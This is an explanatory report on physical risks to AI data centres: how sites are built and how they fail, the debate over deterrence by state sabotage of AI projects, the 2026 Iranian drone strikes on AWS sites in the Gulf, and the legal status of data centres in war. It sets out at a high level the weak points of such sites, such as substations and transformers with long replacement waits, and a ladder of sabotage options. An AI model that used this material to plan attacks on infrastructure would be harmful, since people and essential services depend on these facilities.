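# Physical security risks to AI data centres and the role of community opposition

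## What an AI data centre is and which parts of it can be attacked

An AI data centre is a building, or more often a campus of buildings, that houses specialised chips for training and running AI models, along with the power and cooling equipment those chips need. The largest belong to AI developers or to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large cloud data centres. These buildings drew little attention outside the industry until drones hit Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026 and, separately, US residents began to organise against new projects. Discussions of risk to AI infrastructure now include both, although drone attacks and zoning objections have very little in common. Distinguishing between them requires some understanding of what the sites contain, how they fail and who gives permission to build them.

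### The parts of a site

The chips sit in racks, which are tall metal cabinets arranged in rows inside large halls. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most AI developers use), stands a little over two metres high and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. The electricity ends up as heat, and air cools such dense racks poorly, so most new AI sites run liquid through metal plates on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, and equipment outside the halls releases the heat to the air.

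Power reaches the campus through a substation, which converts high-voltage grid power for the site. Some campuses also generate power with their own natural gas turbines, either to supplement the grid or while they wait to be connected to it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, typically uses uninterruptible power supplies to keep certain functions running when the main supply fails, and has generators that can power the whole facility, according to AWS's *Infrastructure layer*. Fibre-optic cables connect the halls to one another and the campus to the internet. Much of the supporting equipment has to be outdoors, and Epoch AI routinely finds large sites in satellite photographs, so an operator cannot count on keeping the location secret.

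The largest site that Epoch AI tracks is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses chips that Amazon owns. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, updated in October 2026, puts the capacity of the site's computing equipment at 1,037 megawatts across 18 buildings, and the cost so far at $39.3 billion. Epoch AI expects the site to have 14 more buildings and a capacity of 1,925 megawatts by early 2028, at a total cost of $72.9 billion. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

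These figures are estimates. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cost figures are less certain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the group calculates them by multiplying power by a standard price of $38 billion per gigawatt, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. If this rule is roughly right, computing hardware accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of a finished site.

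Parts of an AI data centre can be running while others are still being built. At New Carlisle, crews began clearing land in February 2024, the first seven buildings were running by June 2025, and the last are due in 2028, so builders will have worked beside live computers for nearly three years. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. They come from many different firms, and Epoch AI points out that it is hard to vet them all. An attack on a half-built hall could damage expensive equipment and delay construction, but it would not cut off users or interrupt a training run there.

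### How a failure spreads and what contains it

*Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* (Robb, 2026) notes that even a brief loss of cooling can force GPU systems to slow down or shut off, so an undamaged chip may still have to stop. In the clearest recent example, cooling failed on the night of 27 November 2025 at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, run by CyrusOne, where the derivatives exchange CME Group keeps its trading systems. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reported that temperatures inside passed 38°C even though the weather was freezing. Trading in gold, oil, interest-rate futures and much else stopped for about ten hours.

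Power fails more often than cooling. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), a study for the Uptime Institute, which researches data-centre reliability, found that power was the main cause of 45 per cent of operators' most recent serious data-centre outages. Only 96 operators answered that question, but power also came first in the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026). Power problems usually start on site, in the backup batteries, switches or generators. A grid failure alone should not shut down a well-built site, though the change-over to generators sometimes fails. Fibre cables outside the site are another weak point, and breaks in them were the leading cause of outages publicly reported in 2025.

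How long an outage lasts depends heavily on whether anything needs replacing. Technicians can often restart a cooling unit within hours or days, but large transformers, the main components of a substation, can take years to replace. Power Magazine reports average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect generators to the grid, based on a survey from the second quarter of 2025. pv magazine USA (2026) cites analysts at the consultancy PwC who put waits at up to four years. Demand for substation transformers has more than doubled since 2019, in part because of AI data centres, and raw materials are short. Donnellan and colleagues report similar shortages of generators and switchgear. Some owners have turned to second-hand or substitute parts, which may have contributed to several failures. These waits are close to the worst case because they apply to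 new orders, and an owner with a spare in storage would recover much sooner.

Cloud companies contain outages through failover, which means switching to a second location that is ready to take over. AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. Zones in the same region can be up to 100 kilometres apart. AWS's *Availability Zones* lists the disasters that should not hit two zones together: loss of utility power or water, loss of fibre links, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. The list does not include a deliberate attack on several targets in one region.

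The layout also does not protect customers automatically. According to AWS's *Resilience in Amazon Virtual Private Cloud*, customers can design applications that switch between zones without interruption, but they have to do this themselves, and AWS does not copy their resources from one region to another unless they arrange it. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) cites security specialists as saying that companies also get few chances to rehearse. CME had a backup site near New York, but its managers chose not to switch to it because they expected the fault in Aurora to be short.

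AI sites complicate this picture because their chips do two kinds of work. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky describes training as the long computation in which a model learns patterns from data, and inference as the much smaller computation that answers a user's request. Users notice at once when inference stops, but the operator can send their requests to any other site that has a copy of the model and spare chips. Distance hardly matters. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a long answer.

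People outside the company may not notice when a training run stops, but the run is harder to move because tens of thousands of chips have to work in step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's engineers handle GPU failures. Usually, one GPU failure halts the whole run, every machine reloads the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state), and the work since then is lost. With 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes and recovery takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44 per cent of the time for useful training. Meta's new method raises that share to 80 per cent by dividing the chips into groups that can keep training while one group recovers.

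Training teams deal with small interruptions constantly, and a short outage means some repeated work and very expensive idle time. A long outage is worse for training than for running a chatbot, because few places have 100,000 free chips on one fast network. Donnellan and colleagues add that builders rushed some large training sites and gave them fairly little backup, though newer ones seem sturdier. Most are too new to have much of a failure record.

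### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts split risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. A threat is someone with the intent and the means to do harm, a vulnerability is a weakness they could use, and the consequence is the damage that would follow. An attack is a serious risk only where all three are present, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the others.

The Aurora outage had a very large consequence and exposed a real vulnerability, but it involved no threat. CyrusOne said that staff and contractors had failed to follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*. Such mistakes are common. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 92 per cent of respondents said human error had played at least a minor part in their significant outages.

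Public discussion often treats vulnerability, consequence and threat as the same thing. Bloomberg Government quotes a former White House cyber official as saying that anyone who compromised a data centre's cooling, fire suppression and access control "could essentially shut down all those computers". That may well be right, but it describes vulnerability and consequence, and doesn't indicate how many people want to carry out such an attack or could.

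### Five kinds of event and two kinds of risk

The same article opens with the drone strikes on Amazon's sites, then describes a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a data centre. The strikes hit buildings with military weapons, while the shooting was at a private home rather than a data centre. Neither has much to do with a resident who speaks at a county meeting. Evidence about AI data centres tends to mix five things that need separate names.

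| Kind of event | What it covers | Who normally deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful opposition | Hearings, petitions, votes, lawsuits, peaceful protest | Planning boards, elected officials, civil courts |
| Non-violent lawbreaking | Trespass or a blocked gate, with no harm to people or equipment | Local police, lower courts |
| Threats against people | Intimidation of officials, staff or executives, and violence against them or their homes | Police and prosecutors |
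| Criminal sabotage | Deliberate damage to a facility or its supplies outside open war, including damage by people in a foreign state's pay | Police and counter-intelligence services |
| Military attack | Strikes by armed forces | Governments and their militaries |

The number of towns that have paused construction measures lawful opposition, and even a large number would not show that sabotage is increasing. Some people may move from one row of the table to another over time, but showing whether and how often they do requires separate evidence.

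A second distinction, between business risk and security risk, applies across the table. Business risk is the chance that a project is delayed, made more expensive or cancelled, while security risk is the chance that somebody deliberately harms people or property. *AI Infrastructure's Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, urges developers to treat community backlash as "a core siting and execution risk". This is a business risk, because a refused permit can end a project without anyone breaking a law. Arson at a building site would be both kinds of risk, because it endangers people and delays the work. A company therefore has good reason to include both lawsuits and arson in a list of things that might delay a project, but the list is misleading if somebody reads it as a list of security risks.

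### How a US data centre gets permission

In the United States most decisions are local, and the procedure varies from place to place. A developer whose land is not zoned for a data centre typically asks for a rezoning or a special permit. A planning commission holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, then the elected county board or city council votes. Residents can speak at the hearing, lobby the members, campaign against them at the next election or challenge the decision in court. The developer also needs building and water permits, and normally an air-quality permit for its diesel generators. The suppliers of water, sewerage and electricity must agree to serve the site, and Data Center Frontier describes them as a growing source of vetoes. In April 2026 the utilities authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, imposed a 12-month moratorium on new water and sewer connections for data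 centres; the city had already paused zoning approvals. State officials can intervene too. Cochise County, Arizona, has scheduled a vote for 9 December 2026 on a SpaceX campus that could draw up to 6 gigawatts, and the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay the vote, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026).

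## Theories of why states would sabotage AI data centres

Most of the published debate about whether states will attack AI data centres responds to one paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), released in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that the United States, China and other powers will threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects, and that these threats could stop any of them from trying to dominate the rest. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which either side could have destroyed the other even after suffering a nuclear first strike. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning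 AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, so the theory applies mainly to sites that could train such a system. It gives states little reason to attack an ordinary cloud data centre.

### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments will treat a rival's bid for an AI monopoly as a threat to their survival. A country that built superintelligence well before anyone else might use it to develop weapons that overwhelmed every other military, perhaps including nuclear forces, and other countries could not rely on its promise of peaceful use. If it lost control of the system, everyone could be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next, because a small lead could then grow very quickly.

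The argument also requires that such a project be easy to find and disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings that give off a lot of heat, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. If all this is true, each state can threaten to disable the other's project, and a government that expects to lose its project has less reason to begin it. This is deterrence by denial, which means convincing an opponent that the effort will fail. Nuclear deterrence works mainly by punishment, so it depends on knowing who attacked and being able to hit back, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM needs neither.

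Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks from least to most severe. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival is building. It could then turn to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to degrade a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Physical attacks on the data centres come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these will probably be unnecessary. The most severe step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder attacks lets a state show how seriously it takes the matter while its rival still has a chance to stop.

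The paper argues that the leading state could not protect its sites, because no current defence can reliably shield an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. The obvious response is to build underground, but the paper estimates that this would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving less money for chips. The first seven buildings at New Carlisle took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, so at that ratio an underground equivalent would take between four and seven years. It would be hard to cool and awkward to upgrade with newer chips. It would still depend on outside power and on staff who might be disloyal, and a rival could attack it during construction.

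Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to preserve this vulnerability. They recommend building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and developing better cyberattacks, so that states do not need to use missiles. They also want states to learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

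### What rivals would fear and what they could see

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with far better AI could not be confident of destroying all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, the attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the victim could deliver bombs by other routes. A nuclear-armed state would therefore remain very dangerous to invade or coerce, whatever AI its rival had built. If Fearon is right, losing the AI race would be bad for China or Russia but would not threaten their existence, so they would have much less reason to attack data centres.

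Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in the same collection that governments act on what they believe, so leaders who wrongly expect a rival's AI to leave them defenceless might still attack. He also notes that China might be content to let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case it would want to spy on US data centres and leave them running.

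In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a decisive gap will open between the United States and China, because China was only about six months behind in 2025 and could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous difference in capability. Nobody can settle the disagreement without knowing how fast such research would go.

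A government that fears a rival's AI progress would still have to detect the threat before acting on it. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that chips and buildings are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. His example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that surprised US policymakers in January 2025 and was developed with far less infrastructure than DeepSeek's American competitors used. An intelligence service may miss a breakthrough and react too late, or mistake a new cloud service for a weapons programme and start an unnecessary conflict. Mistaking commercial use for a weapons programme seems especially easy with data centres, which use the same kinds of chips to train models as to answer customers' questions.

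Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race for superintelligence. They say MAIM would reduce the problem because states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours a halt to frontier AI development, argues that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to obtain them by making the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that ordinary espionage can start the process, and at present it probably can, given how weak they say the companies' security is.

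Where to draw the red line, the step that would trigger an attack, is a harder problem. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at recursion, when a huge fleet of AI systems builds its successors on its own. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no margin for error if the recursion moves fast, and that companies approach it by small steps, none of which looks like a reason for war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, and they argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* supports this argument with an example: NATO has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, and the uncertainty still restrains Russia.

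An aircraft crossing a border is a distinct event, though, whereas AI research becomes more automated gradually. MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor that far more easily, but a large data centre might then become grounds for sabotage before anyone had trained a model there.

### Delay, dispersal and escalation

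MIRI thinks sabotage would often gain a state little time. Developers watch training closely and can go back to the last checkpoint, so covert interference may not set them back much. The usual precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and MIRI says it probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that *Refining MAIM* describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other and both continued more slowly. The exercises are weak evidence, as MIRI admits, because the sample is small and the players were guessing about weapons that nobody has used for this purpose.

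Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it stops no one. Sabotage and the threat of it would make a determined rival spend heavily on protection, and a rival that refused to negotiate after several small attacks would reveal its intentions. This reply is reasonable but concedes a lot, because a threat that only slows a project may not deter a government that expects the winner to dominate the world.

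Dispersing AI computing across more sites could further shorten the delays caused by sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney counters that computing is currently very centralised. They may be counting different targets, since Mazarr is considering a country's whole AI industry, while MAIM requires a state to disable only the projects closest to superintelligence. Large training runs are still hard to split across sites, which supports Delaney's argument for now. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many smaller sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, carry out a large run together.

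Mazarr, of RAND, proposes that the United States conceal, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure and keep spare capacity, so that no one could expect to gain from a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry better able to withstand disruption. Their advice is close to the opposite of MAIM's. Hendrycks and colleagues regard vulnerable data centres as a source of stability and fear that a hidden, fortified project would cause panic. Mazarr thinks the vulnerability tempts a rival to attack, and he points out that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's inability to disarm the other. The disagreement affects where data centres should be built and how they should be protected. Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM should want remote data centres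 and should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity.

The risk of escalation is the most serious objection. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be far more provocative. Delaney adds that the United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile was carrying a nuclear warhead until it landed. Mazarr and two colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs of a breakthrough and is prone to misread them.

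Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race for superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM, and that an agreed escalation ladder at least gives both sides places to stop. They also regard a bid for total dominance as something close to an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. To show that vague red lines can work, they cite American hints that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. But if such hints deter attacks on the power grid, they may well deter attacks on data centres too, which would make MAIM's threat of sabotage hard to believe.

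The objections to MAIM apply to different levels of escalation. Quiet sabotage carries less risk of war but may cause only a short delay, while a missile strike could destroy a site but would be very dangerous for the country that launched it. MAIM works best if an option between these two is effective and carries a tolerable risk, and neither side of the debate has shown that such an option exists.

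### How likely sabotage is

Delaney has tried to quantify the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The first two figures alone imply a 42 per cent chance of such attacks, which is high, although his list of possible attacks includes hacking and the assassination of researchers as well as damage to buildings.

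Delaney presents these as one analyst's judgements. Analysts can use strategic theory of this kind to identify who would have a motive to attack, what means they would have and what might hold them back, but they cannot derive a rate of attacks from it because there is no series of past cases to count. An insurer could not turn Delaney's 25 per cent into a yearly risk for a particular campus. The theory also leaves out some attacks. Mueller observes that a country might hit AI sites to weaken or coerce its enemy in a war over something else, such as Taiwan. Iran's drone strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026, during a wider war, are closer to this pattern than to MAIM.

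### Verified agreements as an alternative

States could also agree to limit the most dangerous AI work and check that everyone complies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a world of mutual sabotage threats with one in which governments first build the means to stop frontier AI development and then use them jointly. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in the first world and low in the second. These ratings are their own judgement, and both work at MIRI, which wants frontier AI development halted. They concede that an agreement would be hard to put in place, whereas threats require little cooperation.

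According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, if governments allowed it, to count the chips and install cameras that show whether any leave. Proving that a known data centre is not training a forbidden model is much harder. Inspectors might re-run samples of its declared work on computers that both sides trust, or restrict the flow of data between groups of chips so that the chips can answer users' questions but cannot train a model together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even at short notice if governments grant a lot of access, but most of the technical methods need years of development.

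The main obstacle to inspections may be the access they require. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so alike and so intertwined that inspectors would have to see a country's commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military systems recognisable.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want many of the capabilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of cheating. But Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will lead to inspections, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking the rules, so their disagreement with MIRI is largely about when to set limits and whether threats should come before an agreement. Mazarr would instead begin with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's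 AI projects. His proposal could make any later limits on what the two countries build harder to verify, because chips that a government has hidden and dispersed to survive an attack are harder for inspectors to find and count.

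## The drone strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026

On Saturday 28 February 2026, US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against the Gulf states. By Monday, three AWS sites were out of action, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. This was the first large attack on an American company's data centres, and it was unrelated to the race for superintelligence that MAIM is supposed to restrain. All three sites provided general cloud services, so they were not AI data centres like those at New Carlisle and Abilene. But they needed the same kinds of power, cooling and shelter, and the attacks show what happens when an armed force strikes such a site.

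### The attack and the damage

Most of what outsiders know comes from AWS's service-status page. In its first notice, quoted by 404 Media, AWS said that "objects" had struck a data centre in one of the UAE region's three availability zones at about 4.30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March, late afternoon in Dubai, "creating sparks and fire". The fire department shut off the power, including the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on. Customers reported outages in a second UAE zone the same day, and The Stack reported that a zone in Bahrain went offline on Monday, 2 March. AWS did not blame drones until that afternoon. According to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026), AWS wrote that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE, and that a strike close to a facility in Bahrain had damaged infrastructure there.

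AWS described structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some places, further damage from the water used to fight the fires. Backup power was little help at the first site because firefighters had also shut off the generators. In *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

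The attack also defeated AWS's separation of its zones by putting two of the UAE's three out of action on the same day. Customers with up-to-date copies in another region could restart there, but those who had relied on the zones alone were much worse off.

AWS warned in early March that recovery would take a long time. Its Bahrain region was disrupted again later that month, but w.media reported in *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* that the AWS status page did not list this as a new event, so the page is an incomplete record of what happened to the sites. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in the UAE zone that had caught fire on 1 March. Haranas (2026) also reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that damage across several zones had effectively taken the whole Bahrain region offline. AWS said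 most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. It was replacing the affected infrastructure and promised an update "in the coming months", but gave no date for reopening.

Accounts of the attack disagree about whether the sites were damaged or destroyed. In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, written in March for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Emily Harding called the damage moderate and the disruption extensive. That was reasonable at the time, but it now looks too mild. AWS has not described the buildings as destroyed, and in September it was still trying to recover resources in the other affected zones. But customers whose only copy of their data was in the burnt zone lost all of it. The AWS sentence that Haranas quotes covers only that zone, but Haranas and Markovic (2026), in *Iranian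 strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, both report permanent losses in Bahrain too.

Data can be lost permanently without an attack. According to DW, a fire at a large data centre in Strasbourg in March 2021 took down more than 3.6 million websites. Many customers also lost their data for good because their backups were in the same building. The Gulf case differs because several sites failed together and the war made repairs harder to plan.

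The evidence that Iran meant to hit the data centres is strong for the two direct hits in the UAE, but intent is only probable for the first strike in Bahrain. That drone landed near the site, so it may have missed its target or been heading for something else. Kahn reports that Iran's Fars News Agency called the strike deliberate and that AWS declined to comment. Iran's claim is more believable because several Bahrain zones were later damaged and because the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that carried out the strikes, said it had attacked Amazon on purpose. But Iran also had good reason to present a near miss as a success.

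### Iran's reasons and its later threats

Iran's IRGC said it attacked Amazon because the company supports the US military, and the Iranian news agency Fars cited the centres' role in the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions, but nobody has shown publicly that it used these three sites. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, found no public information that could settle whether the sites were contributing to military operations.

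The other justification was retaliation. *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post, reports that Tehran called its attacks on data centres and US business interests a response to American attacks on civilian installations in Iran. This justification does not depend on the target having any military use, so it could equally be applied to a hotel or a shopping centre.

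Outside analysts tend to see economic pressure as a third purpose. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article carried by Egypt Independent, groups the data centres with the refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions that Iran attacked to offset its military weakness. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios that Iran was showing how many ways it has to raise the cost of a direct conflict. If this is right, Iran targets data centres mostly because they are expensive, American and close by, and what their computers are doing matters little.

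On 11 March an IRGC-affiliated news outlet published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Harding counted six IBM facilities on the list, five each for AWS and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The Intercept (2026) described the list as a mixture of regional facilities that included data centres, so not all 29 were data centres. The IRGC separately named 17 American companies as potential targets that month, including Apple and Meta, as well as the Emirati AI company G42. As of 20 March, Amazon's were the only data centres in the region that Iran was known to have hit.

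The heaviest fighting eased in June, when the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding. The Associated Press reports in Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) that the memorandum collapsed within days, but Al Jazeera described active hostilities as largely over since June. Both can be true, because attacks on ships continued without a return to full-scale war.

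Iran resumed its threats in October, when Mohsen Rezaei, who heads the country's Supreme National Security Council, warned that cables, data centres and AI facilities could be attacked if intense fighting broke out again. Later that month Iran extended the warning to seven Gulf countries and listed oil infrastructure alongside the digital targets, according to Vedomosti's *Иран пригрозил ударами по дата-центрам в Персидском заливе* (2026). In the most recent threat, at the end of November, Rezaei told CNN that Iran would target data centres that US companies are building in the Middle East if President Trump resumed the war, according to i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026).

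Rezaei also claimed that such attacks would cause a worse financial crisis in the United States than the crash of 1929. The March strikes do not support this claim. Haranas reports that AWS took in $42.2 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, a record pace, immediately after losing most of its capacity in two regions. A campaign against several companies' largest sites would do more damage, but Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, doubts that Iran could carry one out. He told Al Jazeera that he takes the threat seriously and that Iran can cause significant disruption, but he distinguished this from systematically destroying the Gulf's digital infrastructure.

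The threats to cables and data centres are connected because customers can move workloads to another region only while the network still works. More than 90 per cent of data capacity between Europe and Asia runs under the Red Sea, according to the research firm TeleGeography. Iran's Houthi allies captured more of Yemen's Red Sea coast in September.

### Whether the strikes were a first

Several accounts call the March attack the first of its kind. UNIDIR's version of this claim, which covers only documented attacks on commercial data centres, holds up. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles, according to *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a research group that studies war damage to the environment. Kahn's claim that nobody is believed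 to have deliberately targeted data centres from the air before is therefore too broad.

Hackers had already attacked commercial data centres. War on the Rocks cites a report that hackers tied to Ukraine's security service took down OwenCloud.ru, a Russian data centre, in April 2024, destroying 300 terabytes of data and disrupting aerospace, oil and gas, and telecommunications companies. For a customer without a backup, the result was much the same as in the burnt zone in the UAE, although a hacked operator keeps its building and usually its machines.

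On 11 March, the day Iran's list appeared, a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the IRGC and the Iranian army. Harding reports that the strike disrupted their pay. In mid-September Russia intensified its attacks on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications. The Institute for the Study of War, cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*, interpreted this as a search for other ways to win after battlefield setbacks. Morales (2026) reported in *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* that 100,000 households lost their connections and that companies were moving data abroad.

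Ukraine retaliated in October against Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and many other online services. Drones hit three of its data centres, the third in the city of Vladimir, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*. Russians had trouble sending email, paying for things and finding their way around cities. Ukraine then hit an unfinished data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, according to Connor Martin in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

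The Yandex strikes are more informative about AI than the Gulf strikes. Martin notes that the sites housed the company's three supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace. He expects the loss to set back Russian AI but barely affect the global race, because Russia was already years behind. Even in this case, the attackers seem to have wanted to retaliate and cause disruption rather than stop an AI project.

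NBC News estimates that there had been at least 27 wartime attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026, a figure that CEOBS cites and describes as conservative. Most took place in two wars, so the total is weak evidence of the risk to data centres in countries at peace, but it does show that armed forces now consider them worth attacking. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, the historian Phillips O'Brien (2026) expects belligerents to regard data centres as legitimate strategic targets from now on, and to attack them in conflicts short of war as well.

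The attacks may also have exposed people living nearby to pollution. Eoghan Darbyshire, who wrote the CEOBS analysis, argues that reporting has concentrated on lost services and overlooked this risk. Data centres hold generator fuel and batteries, which could release harmful substances in a fire, and many are in populated areas. But Darbyshire's main finding is that very little is known about what residents are exposed to. This uncertainty is a reason to take measurements after an attack, but it is not evidence of harm.

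### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict presumes that a building is civilian unless an attacker has good reason to think otherwise. According to UNIDIR, a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that this depends on what the specific facility is doing at the specific moment. The owner's contract with the Pentagon is not enough, since the work may be running on another continent.

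Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, considers a data centre targetable if it is used solely or mainly for military work. Microsoft, for example, reserves certain cloud regions for the US Defense Department. Most commercial sites are harder to classify because they are dual use, serving both military and civilian customers. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the dominant legal view is that a facility that contributes effectively to military action can become a military objective in its entirety, including the parts that run a bank or a hospital.

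Cloud computing complicates the assessment of military advantage, because the military work might move to another site after a strike, so the attacker would gain little. UNIDIR maintains that the assessment must disregard such backups. This favours the attacker, since a government could not defend its data centre's civilian status by arguing that the work could be done elsewhere.

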